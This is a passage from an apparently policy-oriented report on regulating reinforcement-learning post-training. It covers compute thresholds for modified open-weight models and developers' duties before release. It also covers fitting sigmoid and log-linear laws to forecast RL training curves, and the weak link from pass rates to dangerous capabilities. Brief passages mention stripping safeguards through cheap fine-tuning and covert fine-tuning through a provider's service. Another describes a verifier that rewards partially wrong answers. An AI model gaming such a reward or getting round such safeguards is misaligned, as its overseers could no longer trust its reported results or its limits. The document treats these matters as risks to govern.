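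The simplest remedy is to set the threshold at a smaller fraction of pretraining compute. To cover R1-Zero's RL on V3, the fraction would have to be below 0.24% to 0.48%, depending on how long the answers were. At 0.2%, the threshold for a model with 1.5 billion parameters would be about $3.3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. A single A100 chip running at 30% utilisation would reach that in 1,000 hours, which would cost little more than $1,000 at the rate DeepScaleR paid. Students and hobbyists would become providers under the AI Act, while s1 would still fall below its threshold by a factor of at least 280.

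Williams and colleagues stress that such a rule could burden many people. The model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models when they wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for running and adapting OpenAI models rose from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Most modifiers adapt a model to a particular trade or language and have few resources for legal compliance. Regulators would have to find the dangerous cases among a very large number of harmless reports, and the people most intent on causing harm would not file one. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a downstream modification had caused concrete harm, though they note that causation is hard to prove.

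They suggest starting with a high fixed threshold, such as 10% of the one that applies to original developers. With the EU's systemic-risk threshold, this gives $10^{24}$ FLOP. For V3 that is almost the same as the current rule, but for a model trained with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP it is a tenth of what the current rule allows. A fixed threshold is therefore stricter than the current rule for the most capable original models. It would still not have covered R1-Zero or any of the low-cost projects described above.

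### Testing for a change in capability

A regulator could instead judge a modification by its effects. Aviation regulators do roughly this. A company that makes a major change to a certified aircraft must test how the change affects the whole aircraft and obtain a supplemental certificate, while small changes require much less. Williams and colleagues consider a marked improvement on benchmarks a good proxy for some risks. The main drawback is that a modifier can measure the improvement only after training, so the measure is easier to use for a gate on release than for a gate on training.

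The choice of test also matters. VibeThinker's 74-point gain on the AIME would trigger almost any threshold based on mathematics scores, although the model remains weak elsewhere. A modifier can also remove a model's safeguards without raising any of its scores. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers did this at low cost, and others in which fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened the safeguards. A useful test would have to measure dangerous capabilities directly and include requests that the original model refused. Few small modifiers could run such a test, so their duty might have to be limited to checking that the modified model stays within limits the original developer has already tested.

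### Duties before release

That would move most of the work to the original developer. Williams and colleagues expect some regulation of this kind to be necessary. They propose that developers test how modifications could raise risk and leave a "buffer" in their safety cases for likely improvements. For reasoning RL, this means running RL on the model before publishing it and judging the stronger version that results rather than the version to be released. Original developers have the chips and the expertise, and one such test could cover thousands of later modifiers.

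A developer can't anticipate everything, however, because a year later outsiders may have better algorithms or a stronger teacher to distil from. If the developer keeps the weights and offers fine-tuning only through its own service, it can respond by screening customers, inspecting their data, and limiting or stopping their training. Williams and colleagues give the example of a developer that blocks fine-tuning above 10% of the original training compute, or runs extra checks before permitting it. These controls can fail, since researchers have covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service to follow harmful instructions. Once the weights are public, the developer can restrict fine-tuning only through the licence.

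A licence that capped further training would also create a legal problem in the EU, where a developer must let anyone modify the model freely to qualify for the open-source exemptions. The Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict use in dangerous areas, but a general ban on large RL runs would probably disqualify the developer. Such a ban would not stop someone willing to break the licence in private.

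Withholding the weights is the only remedy here that reliably prevents outside RL, as long as nobody steals them. It also prevents the legitimate work that open weights make possible, including independent safety research and before-and-after experiments that show what RL does to a model. Withholding is hard to justify for a model like the ones DeepScaleR and VibeThinker started from, but easier to justify when the developer's own trial run brings a model close to a dangerous capability, because a developer can tighten a limit on its own training later but can't recall weights that others have copied.

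## Predicting the training curve of a reinforcement-learning run

Suppose a developer has evaluated a model after 10,000 GPU-hours of RL and has to decide how much longer to train before evaluating it again. The developer needs to estimate how much the model will improve with more compute. If the estimate is too low, the model may pass a level at which the developer meant to stop. If it is too high, the developer interrupts an expensive run for evaluations that show nothing new.

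The pass rate, the share of the model's attempts that the verifier accepts, is the easiest quantity to forecast because developers already measure it throughout the run. It is harder to determine whether a forecast of the pass rate can be used to predict dangerous abilities.

### Why pretraining is easier to forecast

Pretraining loss falls along a power law. A common form is

$$L(C) = E + \frac{k}{C^{\alpha}}$$

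where *C* is compute, *E* is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and *k* and α are constants fitted to data. Every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss above *E*. If α were 0.05, for example, that fraction would be about 11%. Researchers can therefore fit the curve to small, cheap runs and extend it to a large one. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trace this practice to work from 2020 that found the pattern across several orders of magnitude. They add that the best-known early studies didn't test their predictions at larger scales, and that DeepSeek did so in 2024.

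In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, like loss, follows a simple power law if the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. They dispute the view, held by many researchers, that benchmark scores are less predictable than loss. Their largest models had 17 billion parameters.

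RL differs from pretraining in two ways that matter for predicting the curve. A pass rate can't go above 1 and often levels off well below it, so the curve has to bend. The training data also change as the model improves, because the model learns from its own attempts, whereas pretraining text stays the same.

Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to their longest RL run. Using the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, they got a predicted final pass rate of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem on every attempt. The run levelled off near 0.65. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours instead gave 0.74. The power law predicted the right level only when they fitted it to late data alone, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours, when little of the curve was left to forecast.

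### The sigmoid law

Khatri and colleagues therefore used a curve with a built-in ceiling:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

- *R*(*C*) is the pass rate after an amount *C* of RL compute, which they measured in GPU-hours.
- $R_0$ is the pass rate before RL.
- *A* is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute.
- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, $A - R_0$.
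- *B* sets how steep the curve is.

With *B* = 1, the model has made 75% of its gain at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 90% at nine times. With *B* = 2, it reaches 90% at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$. On a logarithmic compute axis, the S-shaped curve rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens. Far above $C_{\text{mid}}$ it is almost identical to a power law, so the two differ mainly in the earlier part of a run. *A Survey of Scaling in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) likewise describes RL post-training as having a "structured, saturating scaling pattern".

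The experiments behind the law took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most used a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers kept 1,000 of these out of training. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each of the 1,000 problems 16 times, and the average pass rate gave one point on the curve. The researchers compared training methods in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, and tested variations of it in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

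The fits exclude roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems. The pass rate rises quickly and almost in a straight line during this period, before it settles into the sigmoid. Less stable recipes can also stall early and then recover. The cutoff is a rule of thumb, since a later one would leave too few points and an earlier one would let in more noise. The choice hardly mattered for stable runs, and including the early data in the longest run left the ceiling at 0.645.

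### How well the forecasts held

The main test was a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to the first half and extended it to the end, and the later measurements followed it closely. The fitted ceiling was 0.645 using the first half and 0.655 using the whole run. To measure how much the ceiling varies by chance, they repeated a smaller ScaleRL run three times. The fitted ceilings varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, so they treat differences within 0.02 as noise. They also trained Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta, and a curve fitted to its first 16,000 GPU-hours continued to match the measurements up to 45,000.

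These tests were easier than they sound. The published values for the longest run are *B* = 1.70 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 10,909 GPU-hours. On that curve, the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run therefore added less than 5% of the gain, or about 3 percentage points at most, so a forecast of no further improvement would also have been close.

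The same is true of the other tests. Scout's curve had reached 90% of its gain where the fit ended and 98% where the test ended. For the standard 16,000-hour run, which the researchers fitted up to 8,000 hours, the figures were 90% and 97%.

The results are still useful for a gate because they show that a run that has begun to flatten can keep flattening for another 50,000 GPU-hours without a late jump. They are much weaker evidence that a developer can predict the ceiling while the curve is still steep.

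Some runs stopped following the sigmoid curve. With a recipe based on DeepSeek's GRPO, training became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, apparently because answers were being truncated, or cut off at the length limit before the model finished them. At the standard batch size, performance typically fell once 10–15% of answers were truncated, and it did not recover without intervention. Runs with another method, GSPO, sometimes collapsed midway for reasons the researchers couldn't find. Restarting from a saved checkpoint rescued the 8-billion-parameter model but not Scout. A sigmoid can't forecast a collapse, but a rising truncation rate gives some warning.

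### What moves the ceiling

A developer who changes the recipe partway through a run needs to know whether the change alters where the run ends up or only how fast it gets there. These are the fitted values for five ScaleRL runs:

| Run | Ceiling *A* | $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8-billion-parameter model, batch size 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Batch size 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 | 1.77 |
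| Batch size 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Longer answers (limit raised from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000) | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

A larger model, a much larger batch and a higher length limit all raised the ceiling by more than the 0.02 margin. The larger batch and the higher length limit also slowed improvement at first. After 2,500 GPU-hours, the standard run had made about half of its eventual gain, while the run with the higher length limit had made about 6% of its larger eventual gain. Anyone comparing the two at that point would have chosen the standard run, despite its lower ceiling.

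The loss function, the formula that turns advantages into changes to the weights, also affected the ceiling in the early comparisons, as did the precision of the arithmetic. The chips that generate answers and the chips that train on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer reduces this mismatch, and that change alone raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

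Other choices, such as how the training program scales the advantages, mainly affected speed. Changing the number of attempts per problem while keeping the total batch size the same made little difference to speed or ceiling.

The paper is inconsistent about which choices affect the ceiling. Its abstract lists the curriculum (the selection of problems over time) and the method of coordinating generators with trainers among the choices that mostly affect speed. But in one experiment the ceiling rose when the researchers stopped using problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time, and an appendix describes the coordination method as one of the few choices that shift the ceiling.

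This may be partly because the effect of a choice depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, every ceiling stayed within the margin of error. Even the 32-bit fix made little difference there, though it helped again on Scout. A developer therefore can't look up in advance which changes won't undermine a forecast.

Raising the length limit late in R1-Zero's run made its accuracy jump. A sigmoid fitted before that change would probably not have predicted the accuracy after it.

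### Two runs that look alike early on

Even with a fixed recipe, a forecast made early in a run can be badly wrong. For example, two possible curves both have *B* = 1 and a starting pass rate of 0.30. The first has a ceiling of 0.60 and reaches its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.75 and reaches its midpoint at 15,000.

| GPU-hours | First curve (*A* = 0.60) | Second curve (*A* = 0.75) | Gap |
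|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.003 |
| 4,000 | 0.386 | 0.395 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 0.450 | 0.480 | 0.030 |
| 20,000 | 0.500 | 0.557 | 0.057 |
| 40,000 | 0.540 | 0.627 | 0.087 |
| 80,000 | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.112 |

At 2,000 hours, the curves are 0.3 percentage points apart. A single evaluation with 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems can't distinguish them, because the random sampling of answers alone gives a standard error of up to about 0.4 points. By 80,000 hours, the second model's solve rate is 11 points higher.

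The reason is in the formula. When *C* is much smaller than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the sigmoid is approximately

$$R(C) \approx R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{C_{\text{mid}}^{\,B}}\,C^B$$

Early data can determine only the fraction in front of $C^B$, and many combinations of ceiling and midpoint give the same fraction. It is 0.30/10,000 for the first curve and 0.45/15,000 for the second. Both equal 0.00003, so both models start by gaining about 3 percentage points per 1,000 GPU-hours. We can begin to estimate the ceiling only when the curve bends away from this early path.

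The second model reaches a pass rate of 0.55 after 18,750 GPU-hours, and the first after 50,000. A developer who wanted to pause at that rate, and assumed the first curve when the run was following the second, would plan to pause more than 30,000 GPU-hours too late.

More frequent evaluations would reduce the random error but wouldn't remove the problem, because the true curve is never exactly a sigmoid and *B* is unknown too. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the chess study, also found that identifying a ceiling reliably required training almost to saturation. Of the four model sizes trained with RL, only the smallest, with 20 million parameters, had runs that determined the fit well enough.

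### A law without a ceiling

One response is to stop estimating the ceiling. The log-linear law has only a level and a slope:

$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + b\,\log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the pass rate at a reference amount of compute $C_{\text{ref}}$, and *b* is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. The formula is a tangent to the sigmoid when compute is on a logarithmic axis. It works only over a limited range of compute, because the line eventually rises above 1, the maximum pass rate.

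The first curve in the table shows how quickly this happens. The line tangent to it at 10,000 GPU-hours gives 0.502 at 20,000 hours, where the true value is 0.500, and 0.554 at 40,000 hours, where the true value is 0.540. At about 74,000 hours the line passes 0.60, a level the sigmoid never reaches. For a forecast of one doubling of GPU-hours, then, the choice of law hardly matters, provided the curve is a sigmoid and the developer knows its current slope.

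According to Cheng and colleagues, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used a log-linear law for mathematical reasoning. Meta also reported log-linear gains in training scores for its model Muse Spark.

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues published a direct comparison of the two laws. They used two RL runs of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on mathematics alone and one with some programming problems added. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps and then continued each run to step 350, which took it to nearly twice the compute. They tested the models on five public benchmarks rather than on problems like those in training. Three of the benchmarks covered mathematics, one covered programming (LiveCodeBench) and one covered planning (ACPBench).

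Both laws fitted the first 200 steps about equally well. Beyond that, the forecasts were reliable in mathematics but less so in programming and planning, where scores fluctuated more. Average scores over the five benchmarks were easier to predict than most individual ones.

Neither law was more accurate on both runs. The run trained only on mathematics stayed close to the log-linear forecast. The run with added programming problems began to level off, so the log-linear law increasingly overshot and the sigmoid was closer on most benchmarks. The researchers could not have known from the first 200 steps which law to trust. With only one run of each kind, it's also unclear whether the programming problems caused the difference.

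The fitted ceilings were much less reliable than the short forecasts. For the mathematics-only run, the sigmoid fitted to LiveCodeBench scores had a ceiling of 100%, the highest value the researchers allowed, although the model scored only 35.3% at step 200. The curve's midpoint was more than a million GPU-hours away. For the other run on the same benchmark, the same scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% when the researchers measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as long-run limits.

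They also offer a theoretical reason why both laws work. In a simplified model where RL only shifts probability between existing strategies, the pass rate approximately follows either law over a limited range, and the bound on the error grows as the range widens. This supports short-range forecasts but gives no reason to expect one fitted curve to describe a whole run.

### Forecasts made before the run starts

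A developer may also want a forecast before starting RL, when there is no curve to extend. The chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* suggest that this is possible if the developer has already trained similar models. Given the same amount of RL compute, models with a lower pretraining loss tended to solve more puzzles afterwards. The rank correlation was 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL compute the researchers considered and 0.99 at the largest. A correlation of 1 would mean that pretraining loss predicted the order of the models exactly.

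The slope was predictable too, though less precisely. Models pretrained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and larger models gained slightly more than smaller ones. The researchers combined the two relationships into a single law. They could predict each run well from the others as long as they knew the model's pretraining loss. They found a similar pattern in 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model, which they pretrained mostly on mathematical text and then trained with RL on mathematics problems.

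Within each experiment, these models shared the same pretraining data, fine-tuning and RL method. A leading laboratory that starts an RL run with new environments, several times larger than any run before it, has no such matching runs to compare it with. The slope estimates also failed on easy puzzles, where the stronger models were already close to the maximum.

### What two computer games add

The language-model forecasts above extend to at most about three times the compute used for fitting. Zheng and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, extrapolated much further with small game-playing agents. They trained agents in Starpilot and Craftax, two games that generate new levels automatically, and fitted their laws to runs of $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP. They then tested the forecasts at $10^{18}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP, 10 and 100 times the largest run in the fit.

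The average game score was hard to forecast, and in Craftax a log-linear law didn't fit even the small runs well. The researchers switched to Elo, the rating system used in chess. They had every agent play the same 1,024 levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated ratings from the results. Each tenfold increase in compute raised Elo by roughly 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax.

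At 10 times the compute, the forecasts were off by about 6 percentage points of win rate, too high in one game and too low in the other. At 100 times, they were too high by about 80 Elo points in both games, which means an agent as good as the forecast would have beaten the real one about 61% of the time. That error is about a third of the gain the laws predict from a tenfold increase in compute.

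The smooth trend in Craftax also hid a temporary reversal between agent sizes. A larger agent beat a smaller one at $10^{14}$ FLOP, fell behind it at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and led again at $10^{15}$. The researchers think this happened because the agents first learned to fight enemies and then learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. While they learned the second skill, they stopped using the first. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a single scaling law for every RL environment may not exist.

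The size of these errors can't be used to estimate how large the errors would be for language models. The agents were small networks trained from scratch, whereas a reasoning model is pretrained before reinforcement learning. The laws also relate separate runs, each with a model size and settings chosen for its budget, while a developer in the middle of a run wants to predict the rest of a single curve. And Elo only ranks agents against each other, so it doesn't measure which tasks an agent can do.

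Two findings seem relevant to language models. Whether RL looks predictable depends heavily on the measure, even with the same agents and training. A smooth overall trend can also hide one skill replacing another. Something similar could happen when a language model is trained in many environments at once, since developers often watch an average.

### How far to trust a forecast

If the training recipe is stable and doesn't change, a developer can predict the pass rate on problems like those in training fairly well over the next doubling of compute. Once the curve has clearly begun to flatten, the developer can reasonably expect an error of about 2 percentage points for mathematics. Before that, the developer can still extend the current slope a short way, but an estimate of the final level is close to a guess. Planning around the highest curve that fits the data would be safer than planning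 around the best-fitting one.

The requirement that the recipe stay fixed is demanding. The sigmoid law assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and in Khatri and colleagues' experiments more compute meant more passes over the same problems. Their one joint run on mathematics and programming gave a clean curve for each subject. They left RL in which a model acts on a computer over many turns to future work, although leading laboratories now rely heavily on that kind of training. A developer who adds new environments, raises the length limit or replaces the verifier starts a new curve and needs new measurements to forecast it.

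## From the training curve to dangerous capabilities

To base a limit on a forecast, a regulator has to connect training compute to danger in three steps: from compute to the pass rate on problems like those in training, from that pass rate to general ability, and from general ability to a hazardous ability, such as breaking into computer networks. The sigmoid law covers only the first step, and only while the training recipe stays the same. The evidence for the other two steps is much weaker.

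### From the pass rate to other tasks

A rising pass rate doesn't always mean that more answers are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small experiment in which the two can differ. (RLVR, RL with verifiable rewards, is another name for the method behind reasoning RL.) The model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a rule in the prompt, and write out the 12-digit result. The verifier checks only the last pair, so an answer with only that pair right earns the same reward as a correct answer. A developer could therefore forecast the pass rate exactly and still not know how many answers are correct.

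Even real gains may not carry over to other subjects. Cheng and colleagues trained their Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, and both got better at mathematics. On many other tasks, one model's score rose while the other's fell. The researchers explain this with a simplified model in which RL makes a language model favour the strategies that work on the training problems. Performance on another task improves if those strategies also work there, and falls if RL has made the model less likely to use the strategies that do. In Bansal and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics barely changed after RL.

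In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured more precisely how far a skill generalizes. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside a container. The training covered six basic kinds of problem, such as a rotating container or added gravity. They then tested the model on problems it had not trained on.

| Test after RL | Programs that passed every check |
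|---|---|
| New problems at the basic level used in training | 70–85% |
| One level harder | 50–75% |
| Two levels harder | 15–50% |
| Three levels harder | below 10% |
| Combinations of skills trained separately | 60–70% |
| Motion that calls for a new approach, such as a perfectly repeating path | near 0% |

Problems that combine the trained skills matter most for safety. The model almost never solved them before RL and never practised them during it, so a tester who checked only the trained skills would have missed this gain. Sun and colleagues think the model improved because joining two pieces of simulation code is fairly mechanical. Skills in other subjects may not combine so easily.

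### Sudden gains

Sun and colleagues also studied Manufactoria, a puzzle game for which they invented a new programming language so that no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. On one family of these puzzles, the Qwen model failed even with 128 attempts per problem. RL with an all-or-nothing reward did not improve the model, because every attempt failed.

The researchers then rewarded partial success for a while before returning to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of the programs passed every test. Then the pass rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Researchers call a delayed jump like this grokking. The model made about 346,000 attempts before the jump, at 768 per step, and a curve fitted to them would have predicted almost no progress.

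A plateau doesn't always end in a jump. On a harder family of puzzles, the same warm-up with partial credit left the pass rate at zero throughout. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. When the pretrained model almost never finds a solution, the amount of exploration RL needs to discover one can grow exponentially. The success with Manufactoria came on a single type of puzzle and needed a specially designed reward, so it shows that sudden gains can happen in reasoning RL but not that they are common in large runs.

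*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of when to expect abrupt improvements during training. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right 80% of the time. It solves a 5-step problem about one time in three, but a 40-step problem only about once in 7,500 attempts, so at first it learns almost nothing from the long problems. If the training data also contain problems of 10 and 20 steps, practice on each length makes the next one learnable, and the model improves steadily. Without the intermediate problems, it can stay on a plateau for a long time before it improves abruptly.

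The proof covers a very simple network that can already perform each step and only has to learn to combine them. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a model to multiply numbers of different lengths. The model learned steadily when the lengths covered a gradual range, but when there were large gaps between them, it made no progress on the longer multiplications for long periods, and then either improved suddenly or still made no progress.

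This may explain why Khatri and colleagues saw such smooth curves. They trained on a broad mix of mathematics problems and plotted the average score on 1,000 others. If the model suddenly learned to solve 20 of them, the average would rise by only 2 percentage points, which is about the expected forecast error. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the hardest problems separately.

### Why a new recipe needs a new forecast

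A new verifier, a new set of training problems or a new base model can change the outcome of a run completely.

The Manufactoria experiments show this for the verifier. Without the switch back to the all-or-nothing reward, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 0.01%. The choice of training problems mattered as much. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues prepared the model with one of two other puzzle families of similar difficulty. Pattern-matching puzzles led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles, which also involve patterns, while puzzles that treat colours as numbers left the model stuck at a low pass rate.

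*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested how the base model affects RL by applying the same 500 steps to checkpoints from different points in the training of OLMo-2, an open model. Early checkpoints hardly improved on grade-school arithmetic. Later ones improved when the rewards were correct. Later still, large gains appeared abruptly even with random rewards. OLMo-3-7B went through similar changes, but the gains from random rewards came later in its training. A developer who moves an RL recipe to a new base model therefore can't assume that the training curve will stay the same.

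### Ord's argument from information

Toby Ord has made two arguments about the limits of RL that bear on how it should be regulated. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published, he compares how much a model can learn from each token. In pretraining, every token tells the model something, and Ord puts this at about 3 bits for most of the stage. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns at most one bit from a whole attempt. If it passes with probability *p*, the information in the result is

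$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The pass-or-fail result of an attempt carries, on average, 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, but only 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. Ord estimates that attempts in the o1 era ran to more than 10,000 tokens, and that long tasks on a computer may take over a million. RL would then yield less than one bit per 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens.

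DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts during reinforcement learning could have provided at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, or about 0.7 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, pretraining DeepSeek-V3 provided about 5.5 terabytes, roughly eight million times as much. Yet reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's AIME score, so the amount of information is a poor measure of how much a model's abilities can change.

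Ord accepts that RL has worked well, and suggests that the shortage of information limits breadth rather than depth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody selected, and he recalls that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had many abilities their developers didn't know about until the public tried the models. He expects far fewer such surprises from RL, which mostly improves what developers choose to train. He cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial credit can provide more than one bit, and that much internet text is worth little.

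If Ord is right that the gains from reinforcement learning are narrow, the list of training environments is a good guide to where dangerous abilities might appear, and a gate could focus on those areas. The near-zero scores on problems that needed a new approach support his view. The combined skills in the bouncing-ball experiment and the unplanned shifts in Cheng and colleagues' models are reasons not to rely on the list alone. A leading developer may also train in so many environments that the gains are broad in practice.

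### Ord's argument from thinking time

Ord's other argument is that much of the measured gain from RL comes from letting the finished model think longer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he starts from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, each covering roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. By his reading, a hundred times more thinking raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold increase in thinking. In a later OpenAI graph, accuracy rose from 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold from early o1 to o3, which roughly fits this estimate.

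Ord also compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier model it was probably built on. When their answers were the same length, the earlier model was only slightly worse. Most of the improvement came from chains of thought about 30 times longer, which RL had taught the model to use well. If making the chain of thought 100 times longer adds 60 percentage points, making it 30 times longer adds about 44.

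He then estimates how much more RL compute it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier studies suggest that 1,000 times more thinking would have a similar effect, so RL compute would have to grow a millionfold. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, even the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

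Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that a few points on one company's graphs can't support such precise numbers. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although at much lower compute than o1 or o3. If the RL slope doubled, a tenfold increase in RL compute would gain as much as a tenfold increase in thinking, and the same jump would need 1,000 times more RL compute instead of a million times more.

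A low yield of information per FLOP can explain RL's shallow slope only if the yield falls as training goes on. If RL always yielded 10,000 times less information per FLOP, it would need more compute to reach any given score, but its curve would have the same slope on a logarithmic axis. Longer answers could cause part of that decline in yield.

Epoch AI agrees that longer thinking is often the more efficient way to improve on tasks a model can already solve. But RL also lets models complete tasks that they could not complete before, however long they thought. Ord's split between gains from RL and gains from longer chains of thought can hide this, because the longer chains would not have helped as much without the training. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, estimated that early reasoning models improved on three benchmarks by as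 much as they would have with about ten times more pretraining compute.

### What thinking time means for a test

Test results depend on the thinking budget, the number of tokens a model may use before it answers. Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in RL compute improves scores about as much as tripling this budget. A developer who made that increase but cut the test's thinking budget to a third would see almost no change in the score. Testers who compare checkpoints at a gate therefore have to give each one the same budget, and preferably repeat the test at several budgets to see whether the score is still rising as the budget grows.

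The largest budget in the test should be well above what users pay for today. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about five to ten each year, and Epoch AI gives the same range. If this continues, a result that costs 100 times the normal price today will cost the normal price in two to three years, and people with stolen or published weights will still be able to use the model then.

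If most of the gain comes from thinking, a limit on RL compute controls less of the danger, and rules on how people run a finished model matter more. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, adds that the consequences depend on whether developers use the extra computing to serve customers or to train their own models. If instead Epoch AI is right that RL makes new tasks possible, testing an earlier checkpoint with long thinking can't substitute for testing the later one, so a gate would need new tests after each large increase in RL, including tasks that the model had previously failed at every thinking budget.

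### From general ability to a hazardous one

The final step, inferring dangerous capabilities from general ability, has the least evidence. The transfer experiments tested mathematics, programming, planning and puzzles, but none measured whether dangerous capabilities rose with general ability. A correlation between the two across existing models would help only if future developers trained in similar environments. Two models could have the same average score even if one had months of training in finding software flaws and the other had none.

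Long tasks also magnify errors in forecasting the training curve. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and a developer forecasts that the model will complete each step 95% of the time, give or take 2 percentage points. If the steps are independent, the model's chance of completing the attack is 7.7% at the central forecast, with a roughly eightfold range from 2.7% at the low end to 22% at the high end.

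Trends in general ability offer a rough check on forecasts, but they sped up in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Two years after the change, a forecast based on the old trend would have been about 14 points too low. Growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

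Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, but neither isolates the effect of RL. The index began to rise faster five months before OpenAI released o1, and the scores also reflect better pretraining and longer thinking. The trends also can't settle the dispute between Ord and Epoch AI, because in *The Scaling Series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expected only "a bit of slowdown" in the near term and noted that scores on a benchmark that ignores cost may keep rising while each result gets more expensive.

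### Whether RL is harder to forecast than pretraining

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of the two stages in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*. They collected 682 real training runs and gave forecasters the first 20% of each. Some forecasters only fitted curves, while others were language models that also read the run's settings, description and code. A skill score of 0 means a forecast was no better than repeating the last observed value, and 1 means it was perfect.

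| Forecaster | Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | Mostly reward in RL |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Best curve-fitting method | 0.62 | 0.13 |

Curve fitting removed most of the error in forecasts of loss but only about an eighth of the error in forecasts of RL. Some of this gap reflects noise in the rewards, which lowers the score even of a forecast that gets the trend right. About a third of the best language model's advantage over curve fitting on RL came from reading the description and code, which is further evidence that an RL forecast depends on the recipe. No method could reliably tell in advance which runs would fail. Forecasters would do better if they saw more of the run, as Khatri and colleagues did after seeing half of it.

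Pretraining has a much smaller advantage for predicting particular abilities. Its loss falls predictably, but Pachocki concedes that the loss doesn't show which abilities will appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) gives a small-scale example from Pythia, a family of public models. After about 1 billion tokens of pretraining, the models could hardly use a repeated sequence to predict what came next. By the next public checkpoint, at about 2 billion tokens, they did this very well.

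Howe also shows that such a jump can be predictable when researchers know what causes it. In tiny models trained on an artificial language, a component that attends to the previous token forms before this copying ability appears. Watching for that component gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training run, compared with 50 steps from the best rule based on loss. But when Howe changed the language so that the component was useful for something else, the method gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the copying ability could not develop. Adding a second signal fixed this. Researchers don't have a comparable understanding of what produces an ability to attack computer networks.

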